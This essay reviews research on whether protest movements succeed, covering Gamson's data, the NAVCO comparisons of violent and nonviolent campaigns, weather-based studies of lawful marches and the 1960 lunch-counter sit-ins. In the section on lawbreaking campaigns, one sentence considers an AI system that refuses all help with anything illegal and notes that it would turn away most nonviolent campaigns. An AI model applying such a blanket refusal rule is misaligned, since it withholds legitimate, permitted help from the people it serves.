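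They concluded that violence itself did not greatly improve the prediction, because established groups reacted to it unpredictably. Giugni's 1998 review still counts their work among the reanalyses that support Gamson's finding on violence. The ranking of sanctions may explain the discrepancy, since a group can impose sanctions on an employer by striking, without hurting anyone.

Mirowsky and Ross (1981) asked whether success depended more on the protest group, on third parties or on the situation. They found that factors under the protesters' control mattered most, above all their beliefs and goals, and they broadly agreed with Gamson about violence. Their result supports the idea that protesters can influence their chances, but a group's goals are distinct from its tactics, since a union that wants a shorter working day might win it by petition or by riot.

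Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge to the book in 1980. He argued that neither a group's organisation nor its tactics affected its success once he had corrected what he saw as errors in Gamson's method. What mattered was whether a group sought to displace its opponents, and when a national crisis arrived. He modelled success as a matter of chance over time, with each group having some probability of winning in any given year. If that probability is 5%, for instance, the share of groups that have won after *t* years is

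1 − 0.95^*t*,

or about 40% after 10 years and 64% after 20, whatever methods they use. On this account a group mainly needs to be there when the crisis comes. The student essay reports that the successes clustered in periods of upheaval, and that the yearly chance of success almost exactly matched the yearly chance of upheaval.

Crises could also explain the link between violence and success. If a depression or a war makes protesters more likely to fight and officials more likely to concede, violent groups will win more often even if their violence has no effect. Gamson found that whether a group was active in quiet or turbulent times made little difference, but that political crises did seem to affect outcomes.

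But Goldstone used the same small sample, which has so few violent groups that his analysis could easily have missed a real effect of violence. His failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that none exists. His analysis does show that we can explain which of Gamson's groups won without referring to their tactics.

Gamson replied in the *American Journal of Sociology* that Goldstone was a technician who had lost sight of the broad argument and of the concrete historical cases. That is a reasonable complaint about fitting formulas to groups as different as unions and revolutionary parties. It is less convincing as a defence of the finding on tactics, because it doesn't show whether disruptive groups did better than peaceful ones with similar goals in similar years.

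Frey, Dietz and Kalof reanalysed Gamson's data in 1992. Because Goldstone had disputed some of Gamson's coding, they analysed three versions: the original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. According to Giugni, they found that displacement goals and factional splits were the main obstacles to winning new advantages. They proposed combining Gamson's emphasis on strategy with Goldstone's on outside constraints.

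The findings on displacement and factions have therefore held up best. The displacement finding is partly built into one of Gamson's measures, since a government is unlikely to accept a group that wants to overthrow it as a legitimate spokesman. But this objection applies less to Frey and colleagues' analysis, which looked at new advantages. The finding on factions is harder to interpret, because failure may cause factions if members of a losing group start to blame one another. The advantage of violent groups has much weaker support. Mirowsky and Ross broadly accepted it, but Steedly and Foley found that it added little, and Goldstone found that tactics had no effect.

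### Unions, strikes and the limits of the sample

Unions made up much of Gamson's sample, so studies of strikes offer another check on his findings. Taft and Ross (1969) reviewed violent labour conflicts in the United States and concluded that the violence almost always harmed the union. Snyder and Kelly (1976) found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, while Shorter and Tilly (1971) found that violent strikes in France succeeded more often. The results could conflict because the strikers who turned violent differed, and because employers and governments responded differently.

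Another sociologist, Morris Zelditch, questioned whether Gamson's 53 groups were independent of one another. Suppose one union fights the police during a strike, and a frightened employer across town then signs an agreement with a milder union. Gamson would count this as a success for peaceful methods, even though the first union's violence helped bring it about. If the violence instead led employers to refuse all unions, he would count the milder union's resulting failure against peaceful methods. In either case, comparing the two unions' outcomes would give a misleading estimate of how violence affected the labour movement as a whole.

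The sample also ends in 1945, before television became a mass medium. As Wasow notes, Gamson's study could not account for how television might change what protesters gain or lose by using violence. A group that fought a local employer in 1890 had to worry mainly about its own town and the newspapers, while later protesters could expect millions of distant viewers to watch a fight the same evening. If violence helps only when the public excuses it, a larger and less familiar audience could make it more or less effective.

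## Cross-national comparisons of nonviolent and violent campaigns

Gamson's sample included at most 15 groups that met any violence, all of them American. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a prize-winning book with the same title, which activists and journalists still cite as proof that nonviolence works better than violence.

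### How Stephan and Chenoweth built the dataset

The dataset was the first version of NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Conflict Outcomes). Each entry is a whole campaign; isolated riots and marches are not included. A campaign may last from days to years, and it usually has identifiable leaders and often a name.

The researchers compiled NAVCO's nonviolent and violent lists differently. For the nonviolent list, they searched the literature on nonviolent conflict, checked each case against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what they had missed. For the violent list, they relied mainly on existing catalogues of wars. The most important of these, the Correlates of War, includes a conflict only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, so the typical violent campaign in NAVCO is an armed insurgency.

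Many movements used both violent and nonviolent methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. Stephan and Chenoweth classified each campaign by its main method and counted it as violent if it used a significant amount of violence.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. One that won major concessions but not its full goal, such as autonomy instead of independence, was a "limited success". The rest counted as failures, including campaigns still under way in 2006, such as West Papua's against Indonesian rule. Stephan and Chenoweth left out campaigns for social and economic reform, so the American civil rights movement is not in the data.

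### Participation and defection

Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people. Someone can join a boycott without weapons training, without being willing to kill, and often without leaving a job. A larger campaign can disrupt more of the economy and is harder to suppress. They also argue that soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides when the opposition isn't trying to kill them, and that a government is more likely to lose support when it uses violence against unarmed people.

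Chenoweth and Stephan's "Why Civil Resistance Works" includes a case study of East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had crushed most of the armed resistance. From 1988 a largely student network organised nonviolent protests timed for the visits of foreign dignitaries. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and a British filmmaker filmed the shooting. Three years later, 29 demonstrators climbed into the grounds of the American embassy in Jakarta and stayed for 12 days. East Timor voted for independence in 1999. The protests drew foreign attention that the guerrillas had not, but the vote also followed the fall of Indonesia's president, Suharto, and strong international pressure on his successor.

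The statistical support for the explanation is mixed. Among 234 campaigns that met violent repression, nonviolent campaigns had about six times the odds of full success rather than failure that violent ones had, after adjustment for factors such as foreign support and the country's level of democracy. Large-scale defections from the security forces occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. But across all campaigns, successful or not, nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether security forces defected. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilian officials may have changed sides instead, as many did in Eastern Europe in 1989. They also acknowledge that their data don't record the order of events. Soldiers may defect because a government is already collapsing, rather than cause the collapse.

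### The 3.5% rule

Repeating a claim from a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said in an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019) that active participation by 3.5% of a population "guarantees a successful campaign". In a country of 10 million, that means 350,000 people.

Chenoweth later softened the claim in a 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, which describes it as a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–14 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and a 1962 revolt in Brunei also failed after passing the threshold. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%.

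Even without the exceptions, the rule would be a poor guide to what an organiser can achieve by recruiting more people. It is based on few cases, because few campaigns have ever been that large. People may also join once they expect a movement to win, so a huge turnout could be partly a result of likely success.

### Whether movements choose tactics by their chances

The selection problem could produce a gap like the one between 53% and 26% even if violence helped every campaign that used it. In a hypothetical example, a large number of causes have chances of winning by nonviolent means that are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Those with a chance below 10% turn to violence, which triples their chance of winning.

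| | Causes that stay nonviolent | Causes that turn to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance without violence | (10 + 100) / 2 = 55% | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5% |
| Effect of violence | None used | Chance triples |
| Success rate in the data | 55% | 15% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded almost four times as often as violent ones. Yet if the violent campaigns had stayed nonviolent, their success rate would have dropped from 15% to 5%.

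Chenoweth and Stephan argue that movements don't choose this way. Activists rarely know in advance how a government will respond, and members of the same movement often disagree about tactics, so some take up arms while others in the same circumstances do not. The researchers also looked for country characteristics that predicted which campaigns turned violent and found no systematic pattern.

They also used instrumental variables in the book. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that these included a country's level of democracy and its national capabilities, a measure of state power. A powerful state may defeat a campaign whatever tactics the campaign uses, so state power probably isn't a valid instrument.

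In *Accounting for Numbers*, Dahl, Gates and colleagues model movements as choosing between violent and nonviolent tactics based on their chances of success. They assume that fighters always put more pressure on a government than the same number of unarmed protesters. A movement may still do better without weapons if it can attract many more protesters than fighters. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate this for two movements.

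| | Popular movement against a dictator | Small separatist minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would join unarmed protests | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of winning through protest | 50% | 2% |
| Would fight | 10,000 | 400 |
| Chance of winning by fighting | 25% | 8% |

Suppose a popular movement and a small minority each choose the tactic that gives them the better chance, and the data then show nonviolence winning 50% of the time and violence 8%. The minority would still reduce its chances by giving up violence, just as the popular movement would by taking up arms. Dahl and colleagues note that small armed groups can impose large costs. By one estimate, the Greek group 17 November, with about 20 active members, reduced foreign investment and tourism revenue by around 12%.

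They also report that fewer than 10% of NAVCO campaigns in independent states changed strategy. We would expect this if a movement's size and resources largely determined its tactics, though ideology or habit could also keep a movement from changing strategy.

*Resistance is not futile* (2026) reports that campaigns made up only of politically excluded groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups, but that ethnic minorities have still done better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones. This is some evidence against the idea that weak groups are better off fighting. Comparing only minorities narrows the comparison but doesn't remove the selection problem, since the minorities that remained nonviolent may have been larger or had more allies.

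### Missing failures and fragile estimates

A nonviolent campaign that police break up in its first week may never enter the historical record, while an insurgency that kills a thousand people usually does, even if it fails. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked experts to help them find failed campaigns. In 2015, the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq nevertheless identified 13 South American campaigns missing from their data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data omitted some cases but said Lehoucq might have used different inclusion criteria.

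A few omissions would barely change the raw comparison. In the version of NAVCO used for the book, 57 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Bringing their success rate down to 26% would require a total of about

57 / 0.26 ≈ 219 campaigns,

so the researchers would have had to miss roughly 113 failed nonviolent campaigns and no successful ones. Chenoweth and Stephan tested a similarly extreme scenario in the book and found that violence still didn't come out ahead.

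The estimates that adjust for other differences between campaigns are much less secure. Dworschak reran the book's eight main statistical models and found that in three of them nonviolence had no statistically significant effect by itself. The book's table had marked those results as highly significant because it reported a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. In another model, covering 134 campaigns, the effect was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and adding one made-up failed nonviolent campaign to the data was usually enough to make it non-significant.

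But that model compares violent and nonviolent campaigns of the same size. If nonviolence works by drawing larger crowds, adjusting for size removes much of the benefit the model is meant to measure. When Dworschak stopped adjusting for size, the estimated effect grew, and it usually remained significant with up to 17 added failures. The new estimate may be too high, though, because an already popular cause can both attract a crowd and win. Neither model can separate the support that nonviolence creates from the existing support that made it possible.

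In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Crabtree and Holbein reported further problems with the book's statistics and concluded that the statistics provide no clear basis for claiming a substantial nonviolent advantage. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. According to Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, they released a working paper in August with a title describing the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The critics have not shown that violence works better, and Dworschak, Crabtree and Holbein all reject that reading of their results.

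### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

Most of the campaigns that NAVCO classes as violent are armed conflicts, so its nonviolent category can include campaigns whose supporters threw stones, burned buildings or fought the police. Benjamin Case argued in 2018 that riots were common in the campaigns classed as nonviolent. If he is right, the main comparison shows that largely unarmed movements succeeded more often than armed ones, but not that movements should avoid riots.

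In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 nondemocracies between 1990 and 2004. They give the example of the 2011 Egyptian revolution, when crowds attacked police stations. The association doesn't show that riots caused liberalisation, because a weakening government may provoke riots and also be more likely to give way.

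Alexei Anisin (2020) replaced NAVCO's two categories with four: nonviolent campaigns, unarmed violence such as rioting, violence in reaction to state attacks, and fully violent campaigns. Under this scheme, nonviolent campaigns did less well than Chenoweth and Stephan had reported, while those with unarmed or reactive violence did better. He also added campaigns from the 1800s. He classed none of these as nonviolent, and most of the violent ones had succeeded.

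Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, agree that classifying campaigns only as violent or nonviolent loses information, but they question Anisin's alternative. He classified Madagascar's 1991–93 campaign as unarmed violence, although newswire reports mention stone-throwing in only 2% of its 147 recorded events. Such a low threshold can make violence look effective merely because large movements are more likely both to win and to include a few people who throw stones. Onken and colleagues also object that nineteenth-century rebels could often get weapons comparable to the government's, so their victories are weak evidence about armed revolt today.

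Other researchers have found that riots damage nonviolent campaigns. Onken and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Luke Abbs and Kristian Gleditsch that reached this conclusion, and work by Emiliano Huet-Vaughn that links riots, and property destruction in particular, to lower chances of success. In a 2023 review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth distinguishes organised armed violence, which on average seems to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, from unarmed violence, whose effects are less clear. This conclusion is narrower than the one many readers took from the 2011 book, and it fits the conflicting findings on riots better.

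### Armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns

*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) uses the 106 nonviolent campaigns in NAVCO to test for a radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones. It counts both armed groups that emerged from within a campaign and killed at least one opponent, and separate armed groups fighting in the same country. It does not count property damage or unarmed rioting.

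| Armed group | Campaigns | Full successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 | 60% |
| From within the movement | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Separate from the movement | 19 | 10 | 53% |

Of the 48 campaigns with either kind of armed group, 22 (46%) succeeded. That is 14 percentage points below the rate for campaigns with no armed group, but with so few cases, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The gap for groups from within the movement is larger but only weakly significant, and none of the estimates that adjust for other factors is significant. Chenoweth and Schock therefore found no general benefit from an armed group and no clear direct harm.

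They did find that, in countries of similar population, campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one. People may have stayed home because protest had become more dangerous, or some activists may have taken up arms because their campaign had failed to attract a crowd.

The researchers' case studies suggest that the good and bad effects of armed groups can cancel each other out. They found mainly harmful effects on the failed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961. In the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, armed groups seem to have both helped and hindered campaigns that succeeded. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if the effects in particular countries were large.

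### The fall in success since 2001

*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced a version of the NAVCO dataset with 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013 and found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. Much of this decline does not show in the long-run average. In Diplomatic Courier, Chenoweth put success rates between 1900 and 2015 at about 50% for nonviolent campaigns and 25% for violent ones.

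Success rates have been much lower in recent years. Fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded since 2010, according to Chenoweth's findings as reported in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Chenoweth puts the rate for violent revolutions over the same period at about 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two sets of movements are different, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. The latest released version of NAVCO covers campaigns up to 2019, and Chenoweth has not yet released one that extends to 2021.

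Chenoweth has suggested several reasons for the decline. Governments have become better at keeping elites loyal, infiltrating movements and presenting themselves as legitimate, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017). More groups have also adopted nonviolent methods without learning to use them well, and more campaigns now include people who destroy property or fight in the streets. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth again attributes the decline to both changes within movements and smarter governments.

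Fringe violence increased as success rates fell, which fits the view that such violence harms campaigns. But governments were changing their methods in the same years, so we can't tell from the trend how much each change contributed. Violent revolutions have also become less successful, which is a reason to doubt that nonviolent movements would have done better by taking up arms. Some of the recent decline may also come from how researchers classify unfinished campaigns. The 2008 rules counted a campaign still in progress as a failure, and recent campaigns have had less time to finish.

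### Most of the nonviolent campaigns broke the law

Most of the nonviolent campaigns in NAVCO broke the law, because they faced governments that banned or tightly restricted opposition. The East Timorese who climbed into the American embassy grounds, for example, were nonviolent but trespassing. Chenoweth and Schock say that all the nonviolent campaigns relied on action outside conventional political channels, and the 2008 article distinguishes nonviolent resistance from lobbying, electioneering and legislating.

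In reply to Case's statistical work on American riots, *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* (2022) questions whether a peaceful demonstration in the United States should count as nonviolent action. If it shouldn't, the success of nonviolent campaigns abroad is not evidence that permitted marches work. Chenoweth also says on Harvard's PolicyCast that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed by themselves. The research covers a wider range of methods, including strikes and boycotts.

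The overall success rate could be the same whether lawbreaking helped or hurt these campaigns. Suppose 20 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns stayed within the law. Both hypothetical splits below match the actual total of 57 successes.

| | Lawful campaigns that won | Unlawful campaigns that won |
|---|---|---|
| Lawbreaking goes with success | 5 of 20 (25%) | 52 of 86 (60%) |
| Lawbreaking goes with failure | 15 of 20 (75%) | 42 of 86 (49%) |

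In either case, nonviolent campaigns would still have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. An AI system that refused to help with anything illegal would have turned away most of the nonviolent campaigns as well as the violent ones.

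## What lawful marches, rallies and petitions achieve

Most of the nonviolent campaigns in the cross-national data broke the law, so the best evidence on lawful protest comes from large, peaceful demonstrations in democracies. Several teams of economists have used the weather to estimate how such demonstrations affected later elections, and most report large effects. Researchers who track public opinion before and after protests usually find much smaller effects.

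### Rain on the Tea Party rallies

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement that opposed the Democratic federal government's spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in 542 counties. Because conservative counties probably had bigger rallies anyway, *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as an instrumental variable, comparing counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed dry.

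The researchers studied 2,758 counties and counted 588 as rainy, meaning at least a tenth of an inch fell. Counties that are usually wetter in April may also differ politically, so they adjusted for each county's usual chance of rain, region, population and past votes. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, which suggests that the wet and dry counties were politically similar beforehand.

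In the first stage, rain cut the proportion of residents who attended a rally by 0.082 percentage points. The average was only 0.16%, so rain roughly halved attendance. In the second stage, the researchers looked at the House of Representatives election of November 2010. Republican votes, as a percentage of a county's population, were 1.04 points lower where it had rained. If rain affected the vote only by keeping people away from the rallies, each additional protester produced about

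1.04 / 0.082 ≈ 12.7

additional Republican votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies probably brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

Each protester could have produced that many votes over 19 months if the rallies helped build local organisations. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organisers in 2010, and about twice the turnout at that year's rallies. In a survey taken shortly before the election, people in dry districts were 6 percentage points more likely to strongly support the movement. Representatives from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of 24 that a conservative lobby group scored.

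Neighbouring counties tend to get rain at the same time, so 2,758 counties give far fewer than 2,758 independent tests. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman put the effective number at more like 5 or 10. If a storm happens to cover a region that is already shifting towards the Democrats, rain will seem to have hurt the Republicans. *Spurious Weather Effects* reports simulations in which standard tests detected nonexistent effects of rain up to 99% of the time.

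To check whether their finding was an accident of geography, Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis using rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected a rally in 2009. For the Republican share of the vote, 9.1% of these placebo dates produced a larger effect, in either direction, than the real date. The corresponding figure from an ordinary significance test is about 2.5%. When they combined several measures of the 2010 vote, only 1.2% of placebo dates produced a larger effect. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of geography, though the evidence is weaker than the ordinary tests suggest.

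### The Women's March and Earth Day

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, tried the same method, but rain did not predict attendance. They then used an algorithm to find the best predictor among 50 weather measures, which was unusual warmth. A county one standard deviation warmer than normal for January had 43% fewer marchers than average, perhaps because people went running or gardening instead.

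Using this measure, they estimated that when an additional 1% of a county's residents marched, the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in the 2018 House election rose by about 13 percentage points and turnout rose by 1.5 points. A 13-point gain is very large, and part of it may reflect who was on the ballot, since these candidates can gain votes only where they run. They also explained the effect of warmth only after the algorithm had found it. But temperatures on the same date in earlier years did not predict the election results, which gives some reassurance that the pattern is real.

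Research on the first Earth Day, held on 22 April 1970, covers a much longer period. The day's events ranged from teach-ins and river clean-ups to marches, according to Notre Dame Magazine. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) found that people in places with unusually bad weather that day were less supportive of environmental protection 10 to 20 years later. The difference was greatest among people who were school-age in 1970. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and a higher risk of congenital abnormalities among babies born in the following decades.

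Michael Dickens, who examined the main weather studies in *Do protests work?*, rated this one highly because rain on other dates did not predict birth defects. He was more doubtful about the air quality results. The researchers tested five pollutants and found a clear effect only for carbon monoxide, and one result in five could appear by chance. Even if all the results are right, they may reflect education more than protest. Schoolchildren who spent a day learning about pollution could have kept those views without seeing a march.

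### French marches between two rounds of voting

The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly came second in the first round of the French presidential election on 21 April 2002, which put him in a run-off against President Jacques Chirac. On 1 May, four days before the run-off, more than 1.5 million people joined about 300 demonstrations against Le Pen.

Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, compared municipalities that had different weather on 1 May. Larger protests reduced abstentions and Le Pen's vote, and increased Chirac's. The first round was held two weeks before the second, so they knew how each municipality had voted just before the marches. They also accounted for the many small towns that would never host a protest, whatever the weather.

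Four days is too short to build a network of activists, so these marches must have worked differently from the Tea Party rallies. The researchers suggest that the marches reminded voters that many of their neighbours considered a vote for Le Pen unacceptable. In a survey after the election, people who lived near larger protests were less likely to say they had voted for Le Pen in the first round, even though that round took place before the protests. Chirac won with 82% and would have won without the marches, but the study is good evidence that a peaceful demonstration can change votes quickly.

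### The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020

In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to study the protests that followed George Floyd's murder, and concluded that the protests raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 presidential election. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* reports an increase of 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points compared with similar counties that had no protests.

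The placebo tests cast doubt on the rainfall estimate. The researchers tried nine other two-week periods, and Dickens points out that rain in six of them also appeared to affect the vote. Rain in the period beginning 29 April, almost a month before Floyd's death, appeared to have nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that a wet June often follows a wet spring, so the earlier results could reflect rain during the protests. But they could also reflect a hidden difference between wet and dry counties, and Dickens left the study out of a pooled estimate for this reason.

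Klein Teeselink and Melios also used difference-in-differences, a method that does not depend on rain. But protests were concentrated in larger, more Democratic places, where votes might have shifted differently even without the protests.

Engist and Schafmeister (2022), in *Do political protests mobilize voters?*, looked at voter registration in 2,136 counties. They matched counties that had a large protest with counties of similar population that did not, and found no difference in new registrations. This does not rule out an effect on how registered people voted, or a national effect, since people everywhere saw the protests on television. Some of the protests also included riots, so even a reliable estimate would not isolate the effect of lawful marches.

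### Mellon's objection to using the weather

Studies that use weather as an instrumental variable assume that it affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. The political scientist Mellon reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and found 194 variables that could violate this assumption. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses an earlier version of the paper, which listed 137.

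Part of the argument is that researchers have used weather to study the effects of many different things. If one economist uses rain to measure the effect of protest on votes, and another uses it to measure the effect of outdoor exercise on mood, the second study points to a possible flaw in the first, because rain might have changed people's votes by changing their mood. According to PoliSciData's summary of the paper, direct effects of a plausible size are often large enough to overturn published results.

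The objection applies to every weather study, including Wasow's work on the 1960s riots, but some researchers answer it better than others.

| Protest | Weather measure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party rallies, 2009 | Rain | Rain on 627 other dates | Real date stands out, though less clearly for vote share alone |
| Women's March, 2017 | Unusual warmth | How large a direct effect of warmth would undo the finding | For one main outcome, 18% of the total effect would be enough |
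| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | Rain on other dates | Only rain on Earth Day predicts birth defects |
| French marches, 2002 | Rain | Allowing rain some direct effect on the vote | Finding holds |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain over two weeks | Rain in nine other periods | Six of the nine also appear to matter |

Lagios and colleagues address Mellon's criticism most directly. Their short timescale also helps, because rain on 1 May had only four days to affect the vote in some other way.

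Placebo dates are a less complete answer to the possibility that rain changed the rallies in ways other than their size. They can only show that rain on an ordinary day has no lasting effect. A wet crowd may go home early without exchanging phone numbers, and reporters may stay away. Local newspapers in rainy areas did print about 20 to 25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. If rain worked partly in these ways, the figure of 12 or 13 votes per protester is too high. The rallies would still have mattered, though, because the rain would have affected the vote by changing what happened at them.

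### Little change in public opinion

The weather studies each cover a single protest, and researchers may prefer to study protests that seem to have mattered. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, including the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, climate strikes and the Black Lives Matter protests after Floyd's death.

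They first looked for national changes just after each wave began. They then repeated this for waves that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the later Women's Marches, because no sudden event could explain a change in those cases. Finally, they compared counties with and without protests.

Tweets and Google searches about the protesters' issues rose sharply but returned to normal within about two weeks. For most waves of protest, policy views and voting intentions did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude all but small effects. The exception was Black Lives Matter, where views on race became more liberal after George Floyd's death and support for Trump fell, though some of these results depended on the statistical model. Size does not explain the difference, because the 2017 Women's March and the March for Our Lives both drew more people.

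In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons added election results and legislators' actions. Again only the Black Lives Matter wave had a clear effect, increasing support for Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. They take this as a sign that rule-breaking protest achieves more than orderly demonstrations. But that conclusion rests on one wave out of 14, and that wave followed a murder that millions had watched on video. Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally caused no political backlash unless they became violent, so the orderly demonstrations at least did little harm.

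These findings are hard to reconcile with the large effects reported for the Tea Party rallies and the Women's March, but both could be correct. A march could leave national opinion unchanged and still recruit a few hundred organisers in a county, who then bring out voters nearly two years later. Surveys in the weeks after the march would miss this. The opinion data are also more limited for some waves of protest. A daily survey with nearly 500,000 respondents covered only five waves, and for several others the researchers relied on an annual survey, often with one round before the protest and one after.

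Even lawful demonstrations may also make opposition parties less likely to adopt the protesters' cause. *Protest and Opposition Parties' Electoral Strategies*, by Böhmelt and Ezrow, studied 24 European democracies between 2000 and 2015. When governments faced many demonstrations, opposition parties tended to move their policies away from those of the demonstrators.

### What petitions win

Signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a march, and most petitions attract few signatures. The British prime minister's office once ran a website on which any petition with 500 signatures received an official reply. In a 2013 study, Scott Hale, Helen Margetts and Taha Yasseri tracked more than 8,000 of these petitions and found that about 94% never reached 500. A reply did not commit the government to anything, so the share that changed a policy was presumably smaller than the roughly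 6% that qualified for a reply.

In the 1830s American abolitionists sent Congress thousands of petitions, many asking it to end slavery in the District of Columbia. The House of Representatives responded in 1836 with a "gag rule", under which it set such petitions aside without discussion, and it kept versions of the rule until 1844. Congress did not abolish slavery in the District until 1862, during the Civil War.

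The antislavery petition campaign did, however, train activists. In a 2014 paper, *When Canvassers Became Activists*, the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore analysed more than 8,500 of the petitions, dating from 1833 to 1845. Women canvassers collected at least 50% more signatures than men did with the same petitions in the same places. Several important signers of the 1848 Seneca Falls declaration on women's rights had canvassed against slavery. In a separate sample of activists from after the Civil War, women were four times as likely as men to have been antislavery canvassers. Women already inclined to activism may have been more likely to volunteer, so canvassing may not explain all of their later work. But it gave them practice in persuasion and organising at a time when they could not vote.

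### Whether lawful protest succeeded without illegal protest

The best-supported effect of lawful mass protest is on elections. The Tea Party rallies and the French marches both changed how many votes a candidate received, and the Tea Party rallies also built a lasting organisation. In both cases the protesters could vote, and a major party or candidate stood to gain from their support. A group that cannot vote, or that no major party wants to represent, has less reason to expect similar results.

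The French marches are also the clearest case of lawful protest working without an illegal campaign beside it. The press reported no violence, and the episode lasted two weeks. The Tea Party was largely law-abiding too, although vandals broke windows at several Democratic offices during the fight over health-care reform in 2010. Police made almost no arrests at the Women's March, but the day before, other opponents of Trump had smashed windows in Washington, and police had arrested more than 200 people. While some abolitionists collected signatures, others broke federal law by sheltering people who had escaped from slavery.

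Comparing counties removes only part of this complication. Voters in warm and cool counties saw the same news from Washington, so the broken windows cannot explain why the counties later voted differently. But the broken windows could still have changed the effect of every march in the country, for instance by making the marchers look moderate, and the comparison would not detect that. The weather studies also don't compare tactics, so they cannot show whether the same people would have won more by sitting down in the road.

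## What sit-ins and blockades add to lawful protest

Ideally, researchers would measure what lawbreaking adds by comparing nonviolent illegal protests with lawful ones that had the same cause, size and target. Nobody has done quite that, but some of the closest evidence comes from the sit-ins that Black students held at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960.

### The lunch-counter sit-ins

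The wave of sit-ins began on 1 February 1960 with four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, and reached more than 60 cities by mid-April. Department and variety stores sold goods to Black customers but would not let them sit down to eat. Students who sat down anyway risked arrest, though police did not arrest them everywhere.

*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) compared 334 cities in 14 Southern and border states. It recorded whether each city had a sit-in before 15 April 1960 and whether at least one lunch counter there had desegregated by December 1961. No city in the study desegregated its counters until May 1960, so all the sit-ins it counted came before any desegregation.

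| | Cities | Desegregated by December 1961 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-in by mid-April 1960 | 66 | 41 | 62% |
| No sit-in by then | 268 | 49 | 18% |

Sit-ins were more common in cities with many Black college students and fewer white voters who backed strict segregationists, so some of those cities might have desegregated anyway. Biggs and Andrews therefore adjusted for about 20 local characteristics, including civil rights organisations, segregationist votes and Black incomes. After this adjustment, a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about 4.8, which would raise a 10% chance to about 35%. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a multiplier from about 1.6 to 15.

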